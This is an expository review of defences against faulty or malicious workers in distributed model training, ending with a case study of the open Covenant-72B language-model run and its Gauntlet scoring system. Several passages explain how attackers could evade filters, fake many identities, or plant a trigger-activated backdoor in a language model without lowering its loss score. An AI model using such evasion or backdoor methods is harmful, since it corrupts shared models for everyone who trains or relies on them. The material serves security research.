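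Every worker keeps a tracker, a running estimate of the average gradient across the network. In each round, it averages its tracker with those of its neighbours, adds its own latest gradient and subtracts its previous one. If all workers are honest, the average of the trackers always equals the average of the current gradients. Workers can therefore follow the gradient of the whole network's loss even if their own data are unusual.

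The defence works in three steps:

1. For each neighbour, the worker calculates a suspicion score from the previous round's models and trackers. The score adds up the squared distance between the two models and the squared distance between the two trackers, each relative to the vectors' own size.
2. It keeps the link if the score is below a set tolerance. Above that, the probability of keeping the link falls exponentially as the score rises.
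3. It shortens any remaining difference longer than a fixed radius τ and takes the weighted average. The weight of a dropped link goes back to the worker itself.

The third step preserves the average of the honest workers because the corrections at the two ends of each honest link cancel. Trimming can shift that average even when it removes every forged value.

In an idealised case, the workers drop every link to a Byzantine worker and keep the honest network connected. With a constant gradient step size α, the squared distance between the average honest model and the right answer has a floor of order ασ²/(c|H|), plus a smaller term proportional to α²σ². Here σ² is the noise variance and c is the smallest curvature of the honest average loss. Differences in the workers' data leave no error floor. This is consistent with the earlier limits because the idealised case assumes that the workers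 already know which workers are Byzantine.

The actual scoring rule does not fully achieve this, because a score cannot exceed 8 and so the probability of keeping a link is always above zero. The forged tracker messages that get through would accumulate, since ordinary gradient tracking never removes an old error from the average tracker. Dezhboro and colleagues therefore shrink each tracker by a fraction β in every round.

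Let ζ be the largest total weight of any honest worker's Byzantine neighbours, multiplied by τ. This is the furthest that forged messages can push a worker in one round. The guaranteed bound on the squared error then includes two terms of order

ζ²/(α²c²) and (1 − β)²ζ²/(β²c²).

The first term comes from forged models, which can push the average model by up to ζ per round. A gradient step pulls it back by roughly αc times its distance from the right answer, so the two effects balance at a distance of ζ/(αc). A smaller step size α reduces the error from noise but increases the error from forged models. With ζ = 0.001 and c = 1, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first term from 0.01 to 1.

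The second term comes from forged trackers. Faster fading reduces this term, but it also makes the workers follow the average gradient less closely, so differences in their data contribute to the error again. Other terms in the bound grow as the honest network becomes less well connected.

Dropping links more often does not lower these terms, because ζ includes the full weight of every Byzantine neighbour, as if links never dropped. The actual error may be smaller, since forged messages arrive less often. The guarantee also requires that the total weight of Byzantine neighbours be limited and that the loss have a minimum curvature, which neural network losses generally lack. In tests on handwritten digits, the version with fading trackers was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the trimmed mean under attacks designed to be inconspicuous.

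The suspicion score can also be lower for Byzantine neighbours than for honest ones. In the three-group network, the honest groups hold −5 and 5, so their models alone give the links between them a score of about 4. The Byzantine workers copy whichever group they are communicating with, so they score 0. If the tolerance is below 4, the honest groups start dropping their links to each other but keep every link to the Byzantine group.

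## What extra information makes possible

The impossibility proofs work because the same messages have two possible explanations and the server has no information that favours either one. An operator often knows more. The honest workers' data may overlap, several workers may have done the same computation, the server may hold clean data of its own, or honest updates may follow a known statistical pattern. Each kind of knowledge can rule out one explanation, but each has a drawback.

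### When part of the data settles the answer

If the server knows that honest workers' losses all have the same minimum, then a worker that reports a loss with a minimum far from everyone else's must be Byzantine. Gupta and Vaidya (2020) show in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* that finding the exact minimum of the honest workers' average loss requires a degree of agreement they call 2f-redundancy. For convex, differentiable losses, this means that every group of n − 2f honest workers has the same minimisers as all the honest workers together.

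2f-redundancy allows each honest worker to hold little information, but it requires all their gradients to be zero at a common minimiser. If two groups of n − 2f honest workers differ in only one member, the gradients in each group sum to zero at that point, so the two members that differ must have equal gradients there. The same holds for any pair of honest workers, so all honest gradients are equal. Since they also sum to zero, each of them is zero.

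The proof that exact recovery needs this property starts with n workers that behave as if they had convex losses L₁, …, Lₙ. They may all be honest, or worker i alone may be Byzantine and have invented its loss. The output x must be correct in both cases, so the gradients at x add up to zero with or without worker i's. Worker i's gradient at x must then be zero. The same holds for every worker, so all the losses have a minimum at x.

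A second pair of scenarios shows why n − 2f honest workers must be enough to determine the answer. Suppose n − 2f honest workers also share a minimiser y that does not minimise the losses of the other f honest workers. The f Byzantine workers can then report false losses whose only minimum is y. The same reports would arise if those f workers were honest and the f workers whose losses y does not minimise were Byzantine. The answer y is wrong in the first scenario but is the only right answer in the second.

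With 2f-redundancy, a server that knows every reported loss can find the answer by searching for a group of n − f workers in which every subgroup of n − 2f has the same minimisers as the whole group. Such a group exists because any n − f honest workers pass this test. A group that passes may include Byzantine workers, but at least n − 2f of its members are honest. Those members have the same minimisers as the group and, by redundancy, as all the honest workers.

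### An example from linear regression

Suppose four workers fit a model that predicts w₁a + w₂b from the inputs a and b, and one of them may be Byzantine. Each worker has a single data point:

| Worker | a | b | Reported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 (Byzantine) | 1 | −1 | 5 |

No single worker's report determines both parameters, but any two honest reports together give w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. This solution fits three of the four reports. Any other solution fits at most one honest report, and therefore at most two reports in total. The server can therefore find the right answer without knowing in advance which worker is faulty.

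Redundancy fails if workers 1 and 2 both hold the first data point and only worker 3 has information about w₂. Worker 3 reports that w₂ is 1, and the Byzantine worker claims that it is 7. Each value is consistent with three of the four reports, so the two-scenario argument applies again. Redundancy fails for the same reason in the earlier example with the losses ½x², ½ and ½(x − 1,000)².

*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* shows that honest least-squares losses always share a minimiser if the data contain no noise. The true parameters fit every honest data point exactly, so every honest gradient is zero at those parameters. The minimiser is unique only if the data also contain at least as many independent examples as the model has parameters. With n = 100, f = 10 and 1,000 examples per worker, the data from 80 workers can determine at most 80,000 parameters. A larger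 model might fit those data perfectly and still fail on the other honest workers' data, so having enough parameters to fit everything does not guarantee 2f-redundancy.

Searching through trillions of groups is impractical, so the same paper proposes a filter that needs much less computation. In each round, the server discards the f longest gradients and adds up the rest. A forged gradient can remain in the sum only if the server discards an honest one that is at least as long. Near the shared minimum, all honest gradients are short, so any forged gradients that remain must be short too.

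The cheap filter needs more than redundancy. Let c be the smallest curvature of the honest average loss and M the largest curvature of any honest loss. At a distance r from the minimum, n − f honest gradients together pull the model back with a strength of at least (n − f)cr. At worst, f forged gradients replace f honest ones, and each replacement costs at most 2Mr. The model is sure to move towards the minimum, for a small enough step, if

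(n − f)c > 2fM.

This allows fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine if all the curvatures are equal, and fewer than a ninth if c is a quarter of M. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) proves exact recovery for workers without a server, provided there is 2f-redundancy and a positive safety margin.

### When the overlap is only approximate

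According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021), 2f-redundancy holds trivially if all workers draw their data from the same source. This is true of their expected losses, but their losses on finite samples have slightly different minima. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya therefore allow the minimiser to move by at most ε when any f workers leave any group of n − f honest workers.

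If the earlier honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 are the minima of four losses of the form (x − c)², the average loss has its minimum at 1.05. Removing any one worker moves this minimum by at most 0.05, so ε is 0.05 with n = 5 and f = 1.

The fifth worker can exploit this small disagreement by reporting a minimum at 0.8. The right answer is then 1.05 if the fifth worker is Byzantine and 0.95 if the worker at 1.2 is. Both sets of honest workers have the same ε, and any output is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. In general, no method can guarantee an error below ε.

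A version of the search guarantees an error of at most 2ε, or 0.1 in this example. The server chooses the group of n − f workers whose minimiser moves least when f members leave. The honest group's minimiser moves by at most ε, so the chosen group's does too. The chosen and honest groups share at least n − 2f honest workers, whose minimiser is within ε of both groups' minimisers. The two groups' minimisers are therefore at most 2ε apart, whatever the Byzantine workers report.

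This is useful only if the honest workers nearly agree. If three honest workers have their minima at 0 and the fourth has its minimum at 10, ε rises to 2.5.

For nonnegative losses, Gupta and Vaidya also prove a guarantee that requires no overlap. The server can find a point where the losses of some |H| − f honest workers add up to no more than the smallest possible total for all |H| honest workers. To do this, it chooses the n − f workers whose reported losses have the smallest possible total and returns the point that achieves it. This total is no larger than the smallest total for all the honest workers, and the chosen group leaves out at most f of them.

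For five honest workers with minima at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, and f = 1, this method returns 0. The first four workers' losses at 0 add up to 0, whereas the lowest possible total for all five workers is 80. But the fifth worker's loss at 0 is 100, and its data have no influence on the result.

### Creating overlap by design

An operator who distributes the data can create the overlap deliberately. In *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization-Part II*, Su and Vaidya (2015) give each worker a weighted average of k underlying losses and seek to minimise the plain average of the k losses. This target does not depend on which workers are honest, because other workers also hold the information that a Byzantine worker might withhold.

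If everyone knows the weights, the honest workers can recover the k derivatives from the reports. Suppose there are two underlying losses, whose derivatives at the current x are 4 and −2. Four workers hold the following mixtures:

| Worker | Share of loss 1 | Share of loss 2 | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | −0.5 |

If worker 3 sends 10 instead of 1, the derivatives 4 and −2 still fit the other three reports. No other pair fits three reports, because any two honest reports determine both derivatives. The honest workers can then take the same gradient step as in a run without faults.

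As in an error-correcting code, changing the underlying derivatives must change at least 2f + 1 reports, so that f false reports cannot make one set of derivatives look like another. Su and Vaidya illustrate this with a repetition code, which would give each of the two losses to three separate workers. That takes six workers instead of four, but both schemes need six evaluations in total because workers 3 and 4 in the table must each evaluate both losses.

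With this kind of overlap, the method works for any collection of convex, differentiable losses, even if their minima are far apart. However, it uses a broadcast protocol for every derivative in every round, which takes a lot of communication. The workers must also hold one another's data.

Su and Vaidya solve the problem for workers that do not know the weights only when the losses share a minimiser. If every loss has the same single minimiser and the workers know this, each worker can minimise its own loss without communicating. Gupta and Vaidya point out that a shared minimiser is a special case of their redundancy condition. The 2015 paper leaves open the harder case, in which the weights are unknown and the underlying losses share no minimiser.

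### Checking answers by repeating the work

Liu describes redundant work assignment as a second line of research alongside filtering. In its simplest form, the server gives several workers the same examples and model, then compares their gradients. If one gradient differs from the others, rare data cannot be the reason, because the workers all used the same examples.

Majority voting needs 2f + 1 copies of each computation, because with only 2f the vote could be tied, as in the earlier proof that honest workers must be in the majority. With 2f + 1 copies, at least f + 1 workers send the correct gradient and at most f send anything else. The server then recovers the exact gradient for all the data, including the data it assigned to Byzantine workers, so differences between data sets do not create an error floor.

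With n = 100 workers, of which up to f = 10 are faulty, the server gives each piece of work to 21 workers, so 100 workers do the useful work of fewer than five. Workers given the same piece must also use the same random choices and produce identical results. Different processors may round numbers differently, and if the server tolerates rounding differences, it also lets small forgeries through.

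Further rounds of checking reduce the number of copies needed. The server can begin by giving the same work to f + 1 workers, at least one of which must be honest. If all the answers match, they are correct. If they differ, the server gives the work to f more workers and takes the majority of the 2f + 1 answers. It can then remove every worker whose answer differs from the majority. Each dispute exposes at least one Byzantine worker, so a run has at most f disputes. In all other rounds, f + 1 copies are enough, which means 11 instead of 21 when f = 10.

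A server that can do a little computing can resolve disagreements without calling in more workers. Suppose two workers disagree about the sum of the gradients for 1,024 examples. The server asks both for the sums over each half and continues with a half on which they disagree. After ten such steps, only one example remains. The server computes that gradient and removes whichever worker was wrong. Each piece of work still needs f + 1 copies, but the method no longer needs an honest majority, because the server settles every dispute itself.

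With fewer than f + 1 copies, all the workers assigned to a piece of work may be Byzantine, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct result. Small groups can still help when the server combines them with a filter. If 99 of the 100 workers form 33 groups of three and each group votes, ten Byzantine workers can control at most five groups. If the server assigns the groups at random, the Byzantine workers control fewer than one group on average. The server then applies the median or another robust rule to the 33 results. It can keep the differences between honest results small by giving every group a random sample of the data.

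Random checks take even less computation. If the server recomputes one update in ten, chosen at random, a Byzantine worker sends an average of nine forged updates before the server catches it. Since a single extreme update can ruin a model, the server also needs a filter that limits the damage from each round.

None of these schemes works if data owners refuse to share their data, as in most federated learning. They also verify only the computation, so if the examples contain false labels, all honest copies will return the same wrong gradient.

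### Testing updates on trusted data

A server that holds clean data can test updates even when most workers are Byzantine. Workers don't need each other's data for this, as they do for replication. In the earlier example with the updates 0, 0, 1,000 and 1,000, a few clean data points might show which pair improves the model.

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) explains how Bant, the method mentioned earlier, uses such a sample to weight each update. For every update, the server calculates how much the loss on its sample would fall if it took a step using that update alone. It ignores updates that would not reduce the loss and weights the others in proportion to the reduction. To smooth out noise, it averages these weights with those from earlier rounds.

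Suppose the sample loss is ½x², the model is at x = 1 and the step size is 0.1. Two honest workers send 1.0 and 1.2, and three Byzantine workers send −1. The honest updates would reduce the loss by 0.095 and 0.113, while the Byzantine updates would raise it. If the server used no weights from earlier rounds, it would combine the two honest updates into about 1.11, whereas the median of all five updates would be −1.

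Bant does not need to know how many workers are Byzantine. Its guarantee requires one honest worker, and the server itself can count as that worker. It also requires each honest worker's gradient to satisfy a (G, B) bound on its distance from the average gradient, with B² at most 1/12. This is much stricter than the condition for a robust rule with few faulty workers. For a convex sample loss and a small step size, the bound on the squared gradient approaches

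3G² + 4ζ(N).

ζ(N) bounds the squared gap between the server's gradient on its N trusted examples and its gradient on the full source of those examples. ζ(N) shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The floor does not rise with the number of Byzantine workers, but the bound on training time grows in proportion to n/|H|.

The floor also remains when few workers are Byzantine. With 20 workers, one of them Byzantine, and B = 0, a rule with the smallest possible κ would have a floor of about 0.056G².

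A server could even get a smaller bound by ignoring the workers and minimising only its loss on the trusted sample. Its gradient on that sample is then zero, and under the same assumptions the squared gradient of the average loss is at most 2.4(G² + ζ(N)). The theorem therefore does not show that using the workers' updates improves on training with the trusted sample alone, so the case for Bant rests on its experiments.

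In one of these, five hospitals trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms. The server tested updates on only 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The table shows F1 scores for atrial fibrillation, which are high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms.

| Method | No attack | Three hospitals, false labels | Majority, random gradients | Four hospitals, reversed gradients | Two hospitals, inconspicuous shifts |
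|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SimBant | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

FLTrust is an older method that also uses trusted data. SimBant, a variant of Bant, compares each worker's predictions on the trusted data with the server's. Bant did well even when four of the five hospitals were Byzantine, but its score fell from 0.83 to 0.68. Under the same attack, the measure MBZUAI used for its reported score of 0.956 fell only from 0.953 to 0.946, so it barely reflects this loss.

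Molodtsov and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 trusted images, and report that their methods again withstood every attack. But none of the five kinds of attack they describe targeted the trusted sample. An attacker who knows roughly what the sample contains could have a Byzantine worker send an update that improves the model on those cases and damages it on others. The server may also ignore an update from an honest worker with rare data, because that update can raise the loss on a sample that lacks such cases.

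### Identifying faulty workers by their statistics

A server or neighbour without trusted data can still look for workers whose updates come from a different distribution. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to remove the error floor in a network without a server. The workers first train with an existing robust method. They then run a single test to identify Byzantine neighbours, cut the incoming links from them, and continue with ordinary weighted averaging.

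In the test, each worker splits a set of unused examples into two halves and sends the gradient for each half. Its neighbours subtract a robust estimate of the average gradient from both and multiply the two differences to get a score. An honest worker's differences are independent noise, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a worker has a different data distribution, its gradients should differ from the average in the same direction both times, so its score should be large and positive. For example, if the gradients are single numbers and the estimated average is 0, an honest worker might send 0.2 and −0.1 and score −0.02, while a Byzantine worker that sends 2 and 2.1 scores 4.2.

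Each worker uses the negative scores to set its threshold r. Since honest scores are roughly symmetric around zero, the number of scores below −r estimates how many honest neighbours score above r. The worker picks the smallest r at which this estimate is an acceptably small share of all the scores above r. Suppose four honest neighbours score −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and two Byzantine ones score 4 and 4.2. If the acceptable share is 20%, the threshold is 0.3, and the worker cuts off only the two Byzantine neighbours.

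Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this test finds every Byzantine neighbour and wrongly flags few honest ones. Training can then converge with no error floor, at the same order of speed as without faults. The bound on false positives is meaningful only in very large networks. When there are few Byzantine neighbours, it allows up to 2(log m)³ false positives among m workers. With natural logarithms, this is about 195 for 100 workers and about 1,560 for 10,000.

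The result is consistent with the impossibility proofs because it assumes that all honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, which rules out one of the two explanations, an honest worker with unusual data. The result's proof also models a Byzantine worker as one that draws its data from a different distribution, and it requires the resulting difference in gradients to be large compared with the noise in honest workers' gradients.

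An adversary can violate these assumptions most simply by behaving honestly until the test is over and sending forged values afterwards. The final phase has no filter, so one Byzantine worker that passed the test can push its neighbours' models arbitrarily far. The running records in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, described earlier, are safer against this attack because they cover the whole run.

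Byzantine workers can also manipulate the test. If one of the two Byzantine workers in the example sends 2.2 and −2.2, its score is −4.84. This large negative score makes high positive scores look like ordinary noise. The threshold rises to 4.84, so the worker running the test accuses nobody, not even the neighbour that scored 4.2.

The guarantee also does not cover a Byzantine worker that always keeps its forgeries smaller than the honest noise. Larger test samples reduce this noise, so such forgeries have to be smaller. Larger samples do not help an honest worker whose data really are different, because more examples make the difference clearer and its neighbours more likely to cut it off.

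## An open training run among strangers

Anyone with enough computing power could help train Covenant-72B, a language model with about 72 billion parameters. The contributors trained it over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the run as the largest of its kind. The organisers did not vet the contributors and relied instead on a scoring system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to use.

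The team had already used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. That paper gives many details that the later report leaves out, although some settings changed between runs.

### How a round worked

Contributors registered on Bittensor, a network that uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to coordinate computing work and pay for it in its own currency, TAO. According to Bittensor's *Mining* guide, anyone who pays the registration price can join. The organisers of Covenant-72B also expected each worker to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips.

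In each round, a worker spent about 20 minutes taking 30 training steps on its own copy of the model. Its update was the difference between that copy before and after those steps. The worker compressed this update more than 146-fold by sending only 64 of every 4,096 values, at very low precision. It saved what it left out and added most of that to its next update.

Workers uploaded their updates to cloud storage, where a validator, the computer that does the scoring, selected at most 20 of them. Every worker downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the result, so all workers started the next round with the same model. The system scaled each update relative to the median length so one very long update could not dominate the average. Communication took about 70 seconds per round.

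### How the validator scored updates

The validator's main test, which is similar to Bant's, gives a worker's update a better score the more it lowers the model's loss on a small batch of text.

A second test checks whether workers did their own work. The system assigns each worker a portion of the training text, and the validator compares how much the worker's update lowers the loss on that portion and on other text. If the update lowers the loss by 0.03 on the assigned text and by 0.02 elsewhere, the worker probably trained on its assigned text. A copied update should do no better on the copier's assigned text than on other text. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator recorded only which of the two falls was larger and kept a running average of the results. A copier's average drifts towards zero, and so does its score, because the validator multiplies the two main ratings.

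Testing every update this way would take too long. In the earlier run, the validator tested five randomly chosen workers per round, ranked them, and fed the ranking into a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It used faster checks on more workers to confirm that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the worker's copy of the model was no more than about three steps out of date. Each failure cut the worker's running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row left about 24% of it.

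### What the team measured and what it claims

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. The team ran these evaluations itself and acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B's MMLU score was 62.5% before a short final phase of training on selected text. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers the model somewhat old-fashioned by 2026 standards.

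These results are good evidence that a training run open to anyone can produce a usable large model, but much weaker evidence that the run could have withstood an attack, since a run that nobody attacks can succeed without any filter.

On average, 24.4 workers submitted updates in each round, and the system combined the updates from 16.9 of them. The other 7.5 workers' updates included some that failed checks and some that looked low-quality or copied, but Lidin and colleagues do not report how many came from deliberate attackers.

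They also count at least 70 identities that contributed over the whole run, and call this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one person can hold several identities, so there could have been fewer than 70 people. On the model's download page, *Covenant-72B*, Covenant AI claims only "20+" participants.

### One person with many identities

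The earlier proofs bound the number of faulty workers, f. An operator who believes that at most ten participants are dishonest can set f = 10 only if each participant runs one worker. If one dishonest participant can register 30 workers, a limit on the number of dishonest participants gives no useful limit on f.

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), proves that a network cannot reliably prevent one participant from posing as many without a trusted authority that certifies identities. Two strangers can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone. A participant with ten times the minimum resources can therefore pass as ten participants. In Covenant-72B, someone with 80 B200 processors could run ten workers, each with the expected hardware.

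The tests must also take place at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same hardware to pass any number of tests under different names. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones is another weakness, because if a newcomer needs only ten to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can add as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with the minimum resources can gain extra identities if honest participants test newcomers at different times. If there are 100 honest participants and a newcomer needs ten to vouch for it, the attacker can present a different name to each of ten groups of ten, and all ten names will be accepted.

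Gauntlet requires every identity to send a useful update within the same round. But the validator runs the loss test on only some of them, and one update might serve two identities. A person could train it on the text assigned to both and submit a slightly different version under each name. Each version would then reduce the loss on its assigned text more than on other text, which is all the second test checks. Lidin and colleagues designed the assignments to stop people from submitting duplicates, but their published simulations do not include this strategy.

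### What fees, deposits and pay change

Bittensor's *Registration burn* guide explains how the entry fee discourages mass registration. Under the default settings, each registration multiplies the fee by 1.26, and the fee halves about every 72 minutes. Registering ten identities back to back costs about 35 times the starting fee.

A buyer who waits between registrations pays much less. Since 1.26 is almost exactly the cube root of 2, the fee returns to its starting level 24 minutes after each registration. Ten registrations spaced 24 minutes apart take 3.6 hours and cost ten times the starting fee. The default minimum fee is 0.0005 TAO, but each project on the network can choose its own settings, so Covenant-72B's fee may have been higher.

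The fee also doesn't discourage bad behaviour after registration. Bittensor, which calls contributors miners, acknowledges that "a registered miner has nothing left at stake". Projects can instead hold part of the fee as a deposit that the contributor earns back by working, but an attacker could behave honestly until it recovered the deposit and then misbehave.

A deposit that stayed locked throughout the run would be a stronger deterrent, but someone would have to decide when to confiscate it. The two-scenario argument applies to that decision too, because an honest worker with unusual data could lose its deposit for sending the same update as an attacker. Even a perfectly enforced deposit would limit f only to the number of deposits the attacker could afford to lose. At $10,000 per worker, an attacker willing to lose $180,000 could run 18 Byzantine workers.

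Gauntlet's pay rule discourages people from splitting their hardware among many identities only if splitting lowers each identity's score enough. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, pay was proportional to the square of a worker's score above the lowest score. One identity that scores 10 above the lowest earns 100 units. Two identities that score 5 above it earn 25 + 25 = 50 units, but two that score 8 above it earn 128. Splitting in two is therefore profitable whenever each half keeps more than about 71% of the original score above the lowest. This is plausible because the rating depends on rank, and halving a worker's computing power need not halve its score.

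The rule has little effect on someone who wants to damage the model and does not care about the pay. An attacker could even fund the attack with earnings from honest work. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated description of the earlier project, puts the top contributors' earnings at up to 28 TAO a day. At that rate, a contributor would recover the default maximum entry fee of 100 TAO in less than four days, ignoring hardware costs.

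Identity checks address the problem more directly. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely. Certification requires a manual or in-person check, and the certifier must cancel lost and stolen identities. With such checks, a limit on the number of dishonest people would again imply a limit on f. But verified people can still lie or work together, and a run that admits only approved participants is no longer open. The organisers of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with ten billion parameters, approved participants in advance.

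### A hypothetical round with 70 workers

Suppose that 70 workers send updates in a single round and 10 of them are Byzantine, so n = 70 and f = φ = 10. Seventy is the number of identities counted over all of Covenant-72B's training, but no actual round combined more than 20 updates.

If the server has only the updates to go on, the earlier results give three limits:

- At most |H| − f = 50 of the 60 honest workers are sure of positive weight. This is the limit for a model with one parameter, and with more than five parameters there is no such guarantee at all.
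- The robustness coefficient κ is at least 10/(70 − 20) = 0.2. In the worst case, the output is about 0.45 standard deviations from the honest average.
- If B² = 2, the breakdown point is a quarter of the workers, so a method can withstand at most 17 faulty ones.

The example assumes B² = 2, a value that was not measured in the run. With this value, the expression for the error floor rises from 0.33G² at f = 10 to 8.5G² at f = 17, so a method's performance would be poor well before the guarantee disappeared.

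Two people with five identities each are enough to make f = 10. One person with 18 identities would exceed the breakdown point, and would need 144 B200 processors if every identity had the expected hardware.

The cap of 20 updates per round makes the same identities more powerful. Ten identities are 14% of 70, but if the validator selects all ten, they supply half of a full round, and no rule that uses only the updates could then give any useful guarantee. With B² = 2, five of the 20 would be enough to reach the breakdown point. Attackers therefore don't need a majority across the whole run if enough of them rank high enough to be selected in a few rounds.

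### Where the theorems do not fit the run

The limits in the example do not apply to Gauntlet as a whole, because its validator can also test updates on text and reject any that clearly make the model worse. They still apply when two explanations fit the test results equally well.

The run also differs from the methods with proven guarantees because the system takes a plain average of the updates after selecting and scaling them. Suppose 19 honest workers send the vector (1, 0) and one Byzantine worker sends (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length. The forged update points partly in the right direction, so a small step along it still lowers the loss. If the validator selects it, the average is (0.98, 0.04). A rule with a finite κ would return exactly (1, 0), because the honest workers agree. Scaling the updates keeps this error small in a single round, but a Byzantine worker can repeat it in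 later rounds.

The definition of an honest worker is also less clear, because Gauntlet does not hold contributors to a fixed protocol. It rewards them for changing their training settings or processing more data than the standard program does. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the loss at first fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of workers, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that contributors had made such changes. The honest average then depends on how each contributor chose to train.

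Differences in data are probably a smaller problem here than in federated learning, because all workers draw on the same collection of web text. But the heterogeneity condition bounds how much workers' gradients differ at a single model, and these workers send compressed results of 30 steps. Two honest workers with similar gradients may send different parts of their updates, which G and B would not capture. The set of workers also changes from round to round, while most of the theorems assume a fixed n.

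### How much depends on the scorer

Gauntlet relies on trust in the validator instead of the assumption that most workers are honest. A dishonest validator could fill all 20 places with its own identities, no matter how many honest workers took part. Distributed learning theory usually assumes a trusted server too, but here the server's job is done by a participant in a market where scores determine pay.

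In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, several validators could contribute to the scores that set contributors' pay, but for simplicity, the validator with the largest stake (currency pledged as security) published the list of updates to combine. It also supplied the saved copies of the model that new workers started from. Lidin and colleagues write that future versions could share out these tasks.

A large stake gives a validator something to lose, but it does not show that the validator does its scoring well. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined nearly two years of data from all active projects on the network. Stake strongly predicted earnings, while performance had only a weak effect. This finding is for the whole network, so it is not direct evidence about the validators in these two runs.

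Outsiders could in principle check some of the validator's work, because the updates are in storage that other participants can read. To reproduce a score, they would also need the test text and the worker's earlier ratings.

Control over payments is a separate concern. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI, the company behind the model, later left the network. Its founder accused a Bittensor co-founder of having far more control than the network's public image suggests, and the company's complaints included suspended payments to its projects. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the allegations.

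### Evidence from deliberate attacks

The clearest evidence of a real attack comes from the project's earlier work. Learn Bittensor reports that on Christmas Day someone disrupted the entire project by sending updates with very large values. The developers needed 48 hours to fix the problem and then strengthened the defences. Covenant-72B scales updates, which should stop this particular attack. The same page says that AI training can tolerate only about 5–7.5% of "mistakes", but it cites no experiment or proof for this figure.

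Lidin and colleagues state that scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine workers in practice, but they give no measurements. Their published simulations tested one worker that processed twice the usual amount of data and another that had fallen three rounds behind. As intended, the first worker's rating rose and the second's fell. Neither worker was trying to deceive the validator, and Lidin and colleagues report no test with deliberate attackers for the larger run.

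The 2025 paper also acknowledges that a worker may do damage before its rating falls, or behave maliciously in ways that the scoring does not detect. Early damage is possible because the validator tests only a random sample of workers in each round. If it tests five of 25 active workers, a worker that starts sending forged updates sends four on average before one gets a loss test. A good rating from earlier rounds may keep it among the selected workers during that time.

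Research on other systems gives only indirect evidence. *SENTINEL* (2026) used more than 75 attack set-ups to test a defence for training in which different machines hold different layers of a model. The defence caught strong attacks more often than weak ones. Each worker in Covenant-72B holds the whole model, so the attacks and the checks are different.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. It is harder for a loss test to detect because a model with a backdoor can perform normally on ordinary inputs. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that adapt a language model together without a server. A single participant could spread a backdoor to others that had never seen a poisoned example, making their models refuse any prompt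 that contained the trigger.

Their experiments did not involve Gauntlet, whose updates and selection process are different. But Gauntlet's loss test measures performance on ordinary training text, which is unlikely to contain the trigger. A worker could therefore add a backdoor and keep a good rating, as long as it improved the model as much as its honest competitors did.
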